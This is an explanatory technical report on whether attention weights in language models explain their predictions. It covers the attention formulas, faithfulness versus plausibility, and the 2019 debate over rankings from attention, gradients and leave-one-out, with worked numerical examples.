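# Explainability scores for large language models and the use of attention as explanation

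## Attention weights, explanations and what a score can rate

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it must carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones, and most current models do so with a mechanism called attention. Attention computes weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Because these attention weights are easy to extract and display as a coloured picture, researchers often present them as explanations of what the model did. An explainability score is a number that rates such an explanation, the method that produced it, or the model as a whole.

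Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything and whether a high explainability score is a sign that anyone understands the model. Both disputes depend on what the weights and scores measure, so this section first explains how they work.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector) often several thousand entries long. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a feedforward block processes each position on its own.

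Each of the two blocks adds its output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one number per vocabulary token, and then into probabilities.

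An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design as part of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its translation model had two stacks of 6 layers, with 8 heads in each attention block. Later models are far larger. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 5,120 heads.

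### How a head computes its weights

Take one head and one position *i*, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream there as the layer receives it. The head has learned matrices that turn each position's vector into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query and the keys serve only to set the weights. The value vector is the information that position *j* offers to others. To find out how much position *i* draws on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products) and divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key:

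$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d*. They suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient.

That next step is the softmax. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights for one position add up to 1:

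$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at *i* because the model masks later positions; otherwise it could draw in training on the very token it has to predict. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a fourth matrix puts the result into a form that fits the residual stream:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

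Each head adds its output to the residual stream at position *i*. (Real models also normalise the vectors and encode word order, which these formulas leave out.) *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) groups the matrices in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together determine where a head takes information from, and an attention weight reflects only this pair. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes and what it writes.

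Suppose the text so far is *dull slow film*, and a head at *film* computes the scores 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum would be about (0.76, 0.33). A heatmap shows the text with each token shaded by its weight, so *dull* would be dark, *slow* pale and *film* nearly white.

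The shading is relative, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. A dark token therefore matched the query better than its neighbours did, but all of them may have matched it poorly.

### One attention layer in 2019, thousands of heads today

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a well-known attention heatmap of a scathing film review, which the classifier rates 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. The word *waste* is among those that stand out. Jain and Wallace's experiments led them to reject the inference, which they call tempting, that *waste* is largely responsible for the rating. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected to parts of their experimental design. The models in both papers were much simpler than current language models, which affects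 what one can conclude from the exchange.

Jain and Wallace mostly used a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer sits on top. It compares every hidden state with a query *Q* by some similarity function $\phi$, applies softmax, forms one weighted sum and hands that sum to a final layer, which outputs the prediction:

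$$\hat{\alpha} = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat{\alpha}_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the final layer's learned parameters and $\sigma$ for the function that turns its result into a probability. In question answering, the query represents the question. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that when there is no question, as with a film review, a fixed trained vector replaces the query or the query drops out of the formula. Either way, each word has one weight for the entire prediction, and the prediction depends on the text only through that one weighted sum. Attention weights should therefore be most likely to explain a model's output in this setting.

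A transformer produces many rows of attention weights rather than a single one. For a text of 100 tokens, one head computes 5,050 weights (one for the first position, two for the next, and so on), and the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B compute about 26 million in total. To draw one heatmap, a researcher has to pick a head and a position or average over many, and the picture depends on that choice. Information can also reach the output without passing through a given head, because the residual stream carries contributions from the other heads, the feedforward blocks and the token's own embedding.

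In both designs, a weight applies to the vector at a position, and that vector doesn't represent only the word there. Bastings and Filippova object to attention heatmaps generally because the representations being weighted may already contain information from other inputs. In the recurrent classifier, the hidden state at *waste* depends on the words around it. In a transformer, the mixing continues from layer to layer, as *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes, so by the middle layers the vector at *waste* may contain information from much of the sentence.

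In recent architectures, attention weights correspond even less directly to individual words. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that apply softmax to compressed entries or summaries instead of individual tokens, models that apply it only to a selected subset, and hybrids in which some layers use other mechanisms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report, describes a Chinese model with layers of 64 heads that select 512 stored entries for attention and skip the others. The skipped entries get no weight, regardless of what softmax would have given them.

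### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most explanations in this literature are heatmaps, which assign each input token a number meant to show how important that token was for the output. Any procedure that produces such numbers is an attribution method, and showing attention weights is one of many. What would make such an explanation good?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. They mention systems that train a text generator on human-written explanations and have it comment on a model's decisions. The comments may read very well, but the training does not guarantee that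 they describe what the model computed.

They also invent a more extreme case, a heatmap tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible and would make better decisions as a result, even though every map is false about the model. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility, or usefulness to the user, as a separate quality alongside the other two, and the invented tool illustrates why it makes sense to separate them.

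For the reverse case, suppose a classifier learned from reviews on two websites, one of them mostly hostile, and the hostile site happens to put a double dash before each reviewer's name. The classifier may come to rely on the dash. A heatmap that marks only the dash would then be faithful, and a developer would want to see it, though most readers would take it for a malfunction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by looking at explanations. Someone who already knew how the model arrived at its output would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons for it. They concede that the field has no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process". Researchers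 use measurable proxies instead, such as comprehensiveness, which is how the output changes when they delete the tokens an explanation marks, and sufficiency, which is how it changes when they keep only those tokens.

### Gradients and leave-one-out

Two older measures of token importance recur throughout the debate about attention, mostly as something to compare the weights with.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. An embedding has many entries, so the gradient for a token is a vector, and a common choice is to report its length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$, where *f* is the model's output for the answer in question. Bastings and Filippova point out that this measures sensitivity rather than contribution. For example, the function $f = 3u + v$ at $u = 0$ and $v = 2$ has a gradient of 3 for *u* and 1 for *v*, yet *u* adds nothing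 to the result. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, which is more sensible here, and the gradient×input method does this for embeddings. Both methods can fail where the function has flattened out, because the gradient there is close to zero even for tokens that matter.

Leave-one-out is cruder and easier to grasp: remove a token, run the model again and record the difference,

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

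where $x_{-i}$ is the text without token *i*. If a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review and 0.60 once *waste* is gone, the importance of *waste* is 0.30. A text of *n* tokens needs *n* + 1 runs. Jain and Wallace, who wanted one number for the whole set of possible answers, used half the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities, a quantity called total variation distance.

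This measure also has flaws. If either *dull* or *slow* alone is enough for the model to classify *dull slow film* as negative, removing just one of them changes nothing, and both get an importance of zero. Bastings and Filippova add that a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the input is odd rather than because the word was important. Neither measure is therefore a ground truth. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but defend the comparison on the ground that each measure at least has a known meaning.

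### What gets the score

Authors use the field's terms inconsistently, so the terms don't help in working out what a score refers to. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report an older distinction, in which a model is interpretable if people can follow its workings directly, as with a small decision tree, and explainability concerns the additional methods needed when they can't. In this report, "explainability" covers both senses, and "interpretability" appears only in titles and in "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a model's internal components and what they compute.

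A more important distinction is whether a score rates an explanation, a method or a model. To score a single explanation, a researcher can delete the words a heatmap marks in one review and record how far the probability of the model's prediction falls. Averaging this drop over a test set scores the method, but only as applied to that model and those texts. A score for a model is harder to define. One could average a method's results on the model, or test how well people predict its outputs, and then compare it with another model.

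A method's average score does not apply to each of its heatmaps. Suppose a method averages 0.8 over 100 reviews because 80 of its heatmaps score 1 and 20 score 0. Each of those 20 is a worthless explanation from a method with a good average. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such unevenness, since an explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong for some inputs. They suggest that a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful only for some kinds of input, and they want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for specific models, tasks and inputs. A good score for one heatmap also does not mean that the method is good. A procedure that marks one word at random in a twenty-word review will hit the decisive word about one time in twenty, and that heatmap will score well.

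Treating a method's score as a score for the model is riskier still. Leave-one-out works on any model whose input can be edited, however complex the model is, and it correctly measures the effect of each deletion. A perfect score for the method would therefore not show whether anyone can follow the model's computation. Bastings and Filippova, who recommend methods of this family over attention, admit that one can hardly understand a deep network's prediction fully from its input tokens alone.

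A model's reputation for transparency does not show that its explanations are reliable either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, which some researchers had considered inherently interpretable before the 2019 experiments cast doubt on that view.

An explanation that scores well on one quality may not score well on another. Sun reports that highlighted tokens can score high on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model used the documents supplied with a question. She also trained models to improve on one faithfulness measure for chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and found that they did not consistently improve on other measures meant to assess the same property.

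## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

If attention weights show how important each token was, ranking tokens by attention should give roughly the same order as ranking them by gradient or by the effect of removing them. Two groups tested this independently in 2019, and both found less agreement than attention heatmaps suggest. They tested small text classifiers that they had trained themselves, with one or two attention layers, rather than large language models. Later researchers adopted the same kind of comparison, but it assumes that the other measures are good enough to judge attention by, which is questionable.

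### Ranking words by attention and by gradient

Jain and Wallace used seven classification datasets (including film reviews, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering datasets, and a set of sentence pairs that the model classifies by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 tokens across the datasets.

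Their main model was the recurrent classifier from the previous section. For contrast, they also trained a model with a much simpler encoder, the part that turns words into hidden states. This "averaging" encoder passes each word's embedding separately through one small layer, so a word's hidden state depends only on that word. Both models have the same attention layer on top.

For every test text they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This statistic looks at every pair of words and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. Ignoring ties, with *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite order among *n* words,

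$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If attention ranks *dull* above *slow* above *film*, and leave-one-out ranks *slow* above *dull* above *film*, two of the three word pairs are in the same order and one is not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

With the recurrent encoder, the mean τ between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. With the averaging encoder it ran from 0.48 to 0.84. A selection of their results (a range means that the two classes differed):

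| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Recurrent, gradient | Averaging, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball posts | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

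A τ of 0.47 means that the two rankings order about 74% of word pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.08 means 54%, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations on long texts were nearly always statistically significant, mostly because those texts contain many words. For the IMDB reviews, almost every correlation was significant, though the average was only 0.37.

### Why the encoder matters

Jain and Wallace suspected that τ was low because the recurrent encoder mixes information from other words into each hidden state. Writing out the gradient shows how this mixing lowers τ.

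They held the attention weights fixed when they computed it. Their reason was that a heatmap reader wants to know how the output responds to a small change in a word while the word keeps the weight shown on the map. Write $a_s$ for the weight at position *s*, $h_s$ for the hidden state there, $\theta$ for the final layer's parameters and $J_{st}$ for the matrix of derivatives of $h_s$ with respect to the embedding at position *t*. For a model with a single output, the gradient at word *t* is then

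$$\nabla_{x_t}\hat{y} = \sigma' \sum_s a_s\, J_{st}\, \theta$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function, the same for all words in the text. In the averaging model, a word affects only its own hidden state, so every term except the one for $s = t$ is zero and the gradient reduces to $\sigma' a_t J_{tt}\,\theta$. The attention weight is a factor in the very number that Jain and Wallace compared it with. A fairly high τ is what one should expect, and it falls short of 1 because the other factors differ from word to word.

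In the recurrent model, all the terms remain. A word with a tiny attention weight can have a large gradient because it influenced the hidden states of heavily weighted neighbours. A heavily weighted word can also have a small gradient when most of the information in its hidden state comes from other words.

### Noise and the missing ground truth

Jain and Wallace raised the main objections to their experiment themselves. Kendall's τ counts all pairs of words equally, so pairs of irrelevant words, whose order may be arbitrary, could dominate the score. For example, two methods might agree perfectly on the order of the ten words that matter in a 179-word review and rank the other 169 at random below them. About 89% of all pairs would then be pairs of irrelevant words, and τ would be about 0.11 despite the agreement on the words that matter.

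They replied that this kind of noise should lower every correlation, and it didn't. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by over 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-pair dataset. Attention and leave-one-out also agreed much more closely in the averaging model on the same texts.

The reply is reasonable but not decisive. In the averaging model, the attention weight also multiplies the gradient of unimportant words, so the two rankings can agree even on words whose order doesn't matter. Gradients and leave-one-out may also rank unimportant words in the same order, since both measure how the output responds to changes in the input. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might agree well with the other measures only on the top few words, but they saw no obvious way to choose how many words to count or to correlate two lists that contain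 different words.

They also conceded that how high τ should be is subjective. But they argued that consistently poor agreement with several measures should make people cautious, even without a ground truth.

The study's correlation analysis drew less criticism than its experiments with altered attention weights. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticized those experiments in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation analysis valid. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the two only as "somewhat agreeing" with it.

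### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test: whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, rather than the words of the text. The encoder has already mixed information between words when it produces these vectors, so that mixing can't explain a poor ranking.

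Their procedure sets some attention weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again, and reruns the final layer. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, setting the first to zero raises the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and that alone might change the output.

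They applied this to classifiers that sort questions by topic or predict the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some models had a final attention layer over sentences, and others had a single attention layer over all the words.

Erasing only the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random item did, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. This mildly supports attention weights as a measure of importance, but even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often near zero. In the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, erasing the top sentence left the predicted class unchanged in the vast majority of texts. Redundancy probably explains some of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

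So they went on to erase items in ranked order, from the top down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should get there quickly, because the items that drive the decision should be at the top. Ideally one would compare the result with the smallest set that flips the decision, but a text of 100 items has $2^{100}$ subsets. Serrano and Smith compared attention with three other rankings instead:

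- a random order;
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- that gradient multiplied by the weight.

Ranking by attention often flipped the model's decision with fewer erasures than a random order did, so the weights carry some information about importance. Ranking by gradient did better. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, it needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of erasures slightly further.

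The encoder affected these results too. In models with a recurrent encoder over words, decisions often did not change until most of the items had been removed, which suggests that the encoder had spread the relevant signal across many positions. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and much sooner in models with no encoder, where attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better.

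A smaller flipping set shows that attention is not the best available ranking, but not that the gradient ranking is right, and Serrano and Smith don't claim that it is. They also point out that a high weight might mark a vector that pushed the output towards a class other than the winner, and their test would count that vector as unimportant. The test is also hard to apply to language models, because with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any erasure might change the top one.

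### Do the other methods agree with each other?

Several later papers treated closer agreement with gradient methods as evidence that a modified attention mechanism was more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and tested whether the established methods agree with each other, as they would need to if they are to serve as the standard for attention.

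They compared attention with five attribution methods:

- LIME hides random subsets of the words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, whose coefficients serve as the words' importance.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- DeepLIFT compares activations inside the network with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, and both approximate SHAP, a method that divides the prediction among the inputs.

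One of their models was Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier. The other was DistilBERT, a compact transformer, for which they used attention rollout, a procedure that combines the weights of all layers into one number per token. The mean τ values for the IMDB reviews show how much the choice of model matters:

| Pair of methods | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.654 | 0.105 |
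| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.585 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.733 | 0.143 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.201 | 0.126 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.219 | 0.182 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.249 | 0.252 |

Across all five datasets, the attribution methods' average agreement with one another was 0.43 on the recurrent model and 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding each SHAP variant's comparison with the method it builds on. Their agreement with attention was 0.18 on the recurrent model and 0.17 on DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT they agreed slightly more with attention than with one another. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had an agreement of only 0.28 across both models.

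Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of these methods because they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. A ranking greatly simplifies a model's behaviour, and several different rankings may be equally faithful. For instance, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, there may be no fact about which matters more. If agreement were a valid test, at most one of these methods would come close to the right answer on DistilBERT.

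*A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a follow-up by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), gives an example relevant to Jain and Wallace's worry about noise. For one film review sentence, the methods' heatmaps look alike at first glance, and nearly all highlight the word *technically*, but the average τ between them is 0.01.

The earlier paper recommends that practitioners use diagnostic tests of explanation quality, while the later one suggests checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judgement measures plausibility, that check can't replace a test of faithfulness.

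All this weakens the case against attention based on its disagreement with other measures, but less for recurrent sentiment models than for transformers. On the IMDB reviews, LIME, which hides words, and Integrated Gradients, which uses derivatives, rank the same model's inputs similarly, while attention ranks them differently. The two methods could agree because they share a bias, but it is hard to attribute attention's difference from both to noise. For DistilBERT, which is a transformer, the other measures don't agree with each other, so they provide no consensus to compare attention against.

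### How much the attended states reveal about the output

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, replaced the rival attribution methods with a statistical standard. They estimated how much the hidden states reveal about the model's output, using mutual information:

$$I(H;Y) = \sum_{h,\,y} p(h,y)\,\log\frac{p(h,y)}{p(h)\,p(y)}$$

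This measure is zero if the state *H* and the output *Y* are independent, and it increases the better one predicts the other. Because hidden states are continuous vectors, they were first sorted into 50 to 200 clusters, and the cluster labels were used in their place.

Within each text, they ranked the hidden states by attention weight. They then pooled the states at each rank across the dataset and estimated the mutual information between each pool and the output. If higher attention weights mark more informative states, the mutual information should fall from the top rank to the bottom. They measured how closely the pools followed this order with a version of τ in which errors near the top count for more.

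Additive attention scores each state with a small neural network. Averaged over datasets and encoders, its τ was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a version with a deeper network and 0.45 for dot-product attention. With a recurrent encoder, additive attention reached 0.92. Jain and Wallace had reported correlations between 0.08 and 0.47 for a similar design on mostly the same datasets.

The two results are compatible because they describe different things. Wen and colleagues assessed hidden states, as Serrano and Smith did, and they acknowledge that they did not trace the information back to the input words. The hidden state at a comma can reveal a great deal about the output, even if the comma itself doesn't matter, because the encoder has gathered information from the rest of the sentence there. Their τ also describes average behaviour across a dataset, so the most heavily weighted state may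 not be the most informative one in many individual reviews, even if the top-ranked states are the most informative group overall. Mutual information also doesn't establish that the model used the information a state contained.

Still, the study gives some evidence that the attention layer learns something useful. With the hidden states frozen and the attention layer trained from scratch, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. With the attention weights frozen at a constant and everything else trained, τ fell on every dataset, by 0.07 on the sentence pairs and by as much as 1.70 on one of the question-answering sets.

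They also found that the order of the weights became unreliable when the weights were close together. In 85 of 99 cases, replacing softmax with a function that spreads the weights further apart either raised τ or left it unchanged at a near-perfect value. Small differences in shade on a heatmap are therefore weak evidence of differences in importance.

We can infer little about transformers from the low figure for dot-product attention, even though transformers use it. The classification tasks have no query, so Wen and colleagues had to replace the dot product in those tasks with a single trained linear score.

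### A model simple enough to solve

Lopardo and colleagues studied a model small enough to analyze with exact formulas, which let them avoid both choosing a standard and dealing with experimental noise. The model has one attention layer with several heads. A special classification token supplies the query, and the model applies a final linear layer to the heads' outputs and averages the results. It classifies a text as positive if the average is above zero. It has no feedforward block and no residual stream to carry the embeddings past the attention layer.

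Take a single head. Let *w* be the final layer's parameters and let $c_t = v_t \cdot w$ be the amount by which the value vector at token *t* pushes the output up or down. Then

$$f = \sum_t a_t\, c_t$$

The output is a sum with one term per token, and each term is the token's attention weight multiplied by its push, which can be negative. Suppose *film* has a weight of 0.6 and a push of 0, *dull* has 0.3 and −2, and *slow* has 0.1 and −1. The terms are 0, −0.6 and −0.1, so the output is −0.7 and the text is classified as negative. An attention heatmap would highlight *film* most strongly, even though it contributes nothing to the output. The heatmap also wouldn't show that *dull* lowered the output, because attention weights are never negative.

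Lopardo and colleagues worked out the gradient for this model. In the notation used here, and for a single head,

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t\left(W_V\, w + \frac{c_t - f}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_K\, q\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and *q* the query. Changing an embedding has two effects. It changes the value vector, which gives the first term. It also changes the key and so redistributes the attention weights, which gives the second, and that redistribution matters more the further the token's push is from the weighted average *f*. Jain and Wallace removed the second effect by holding the weights fixed. The whole expression is proportional to $a_t$, which explains why gradients and attention correlate to some extent, but it also depends on the value matrix and the final layer, which a heatmap of weights ignores.

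For LIME they derived an approximation. When it replaces a word with a placeholder, the word's coefficient is about

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(a_t c_t - a'_t c'_t\big)$$

where $a'_t$ and $c'_t$ are the weight and the push of a placeholder at the same position in a text made up entirely of placeholders. If the placeholder pushes the output neither way, the coefficients in the example are 0, −0.9 and −0.15. LIME then recovers the terms of the sum up to a constant factor. If the placeholder does push the output, the coefficients shift, so the choice of placeholder affects the explanation.

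The approximation requires long texts in which no token occurs twice, bounded value vectors and attention scores, and enough random samples for LIME's output to stabilize. In experiments, it also matched LIME's output well on reviews that had only a few dozen tokens and repeated some words.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient methods and LIME offer more insight than attention weights do. For their model, this is a stronger argument than low agreement because the methods can be checked against the sum. It also fits Serrano and Smith's results. In this model, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is $c_t$, so Serrano and Smith's ranking by weight times gradient orders the tokens by $a_t c_t$. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why "do not" instructions fail in current language models, makes the same division between weight and content, describing attention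 weights as a routing signal and not a direct indicator of information use.

The formulas do not extend directly to such models. Lopardo and colleagues expect approximation errors to build up from layer to layer, and their assumptions may fail if a network contains other non-linear steps. The terms of the sum also stop corresponding to individual words, because after the first layer a value vector no longer represents a single token.

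## Does the prediction change when the attention weights change?

Comparing attention with gradients or word removal is only useful if those measures are reliable themselves. Jain and Wallace also ran a test that doesn't depend on another measure. They changed the attention weights, kept the rest of the model the same, and checked whether the output changed. The output often barely changed, even when the new weights were very different. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this doesn't discredit attention as an explanation, and they proposed four other tests.

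### The argument from alternative weights

The argument has three premises:

1. If an attention heatmap explains a prediction, then the words with high weights are responsible for the prediction.
2. If those words are responsible, then moving the weight to very different words should change the prediction.
3. In many cases, moving the weight leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

It follows that in those cases the heatmap doesn't explain the prediction.

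The original heatmap for the scathing film review highlights *waste*. Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that highlights *was* instead and leaves the output at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second heatmap would think *was* caused the negative rating. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which requires explanations to be exclusive. A prediction may have several sufficient reasons. If a review contains both *waste* and *dull*, either word might be enough for the classifier to predict "negative", and a heatmap that marks only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, but they concede that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

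The word *was* is harder to defend as a second sufficient reason because it expresses no opinion. Its hidden state could still be one, since the recurrent encoder may have put information from the rest of the review there.

### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

The experiment needs one measure of how much the output changed and another of how much the weights changed. For the output, Jain and Wallace again used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. With two classes, this is just the change in the probability of either one. For the weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha}$:

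$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the weights fall on entirely different words. Swapping the first and last of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a divergence of about 0.25.

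They first shuffled the weights. For each test text, they kept the hidden states fixed, reassigned the weights to random positions 100 times, and took the median change in output. For the film review, the median was 0.006. In every dataset, shuffling made little difference for some texts where one word had a large weight, even though a shuffle almost always moves that weight to a different word.

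The other procedure used an optimization algorithm to search for several sets of weights at once, each as different as possible from the original and from one another. The output could change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. For many texts, the largest divergence found was close to the maximum possible value of 0.69. The search was only slightly less successful when the original weights were concentrated on one word.

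The diabetes dataset was an exception. When the classifier predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the probability drops when those words lose their weight. For summaries classified as negative, very different weights gave the same output.

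### Why many sets of weights give the same output

The formula for the classifier shows why such a search so often succeeds. For a model with two classes, write $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for the score that the final layer would give the hidden state at word *t* alone. The output is then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big)$$

If the encoder has spread the evidence so widely that every $z_t$ is about −4.6, the output for this text is about 0.01 whatever the attention weights are.

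Even when the scores differ, the weights can change in many ways without changing the output. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and so 179 weights. To keep the output exactly the same, the weights only have to add up to 1 and keep the weighted sum of the scores at its original value. Those two equations leave 177 directions in which the weights can move. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point less formally and said the search's success was no surprise.

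The function σ also shrinks the effect of changes in the weighted sum when the model is confident. Changing the sum from −5 to −10 moves the output from about 0.007 to about 0.00005, a difference smaller than the tolerance of 0.01.

### Are the weights free to change?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the parts that compute them are trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with ones that the attention layer might never produce. They also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce all of them. Jain and Wallace conceded part of this in their paper, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

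This is a good objection to calling the alternative weights an equally good explanation, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that the output did not depend on how the attention was distributed. Testing whether a part matters usually means putting the system into a state it would not reach by itself, as leave-one-out does when it deletes a word.

The other main objection is that attention offers one possible explanation rather than the only one, so finding a second does not refute the first. A question-answering example that Chaszczewicz retells from Jain and Wallace's paper illustrates this. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights highlight *garden* in the sentence about Sandra, but the answer stays almost the same when adversarial weights highlight *garden* in the sentence about John instead.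 Wiegreffe and Pinter found such cases unsurprising, since the search had just picked another copy of the correct word.

The original heatmap may correctly show that the attention layer matched the question to Sandra's sentence. But it doesn't show the reason for the answer, because the model would have given the same answer from John's sentence.

### Four tests of trained classifiers

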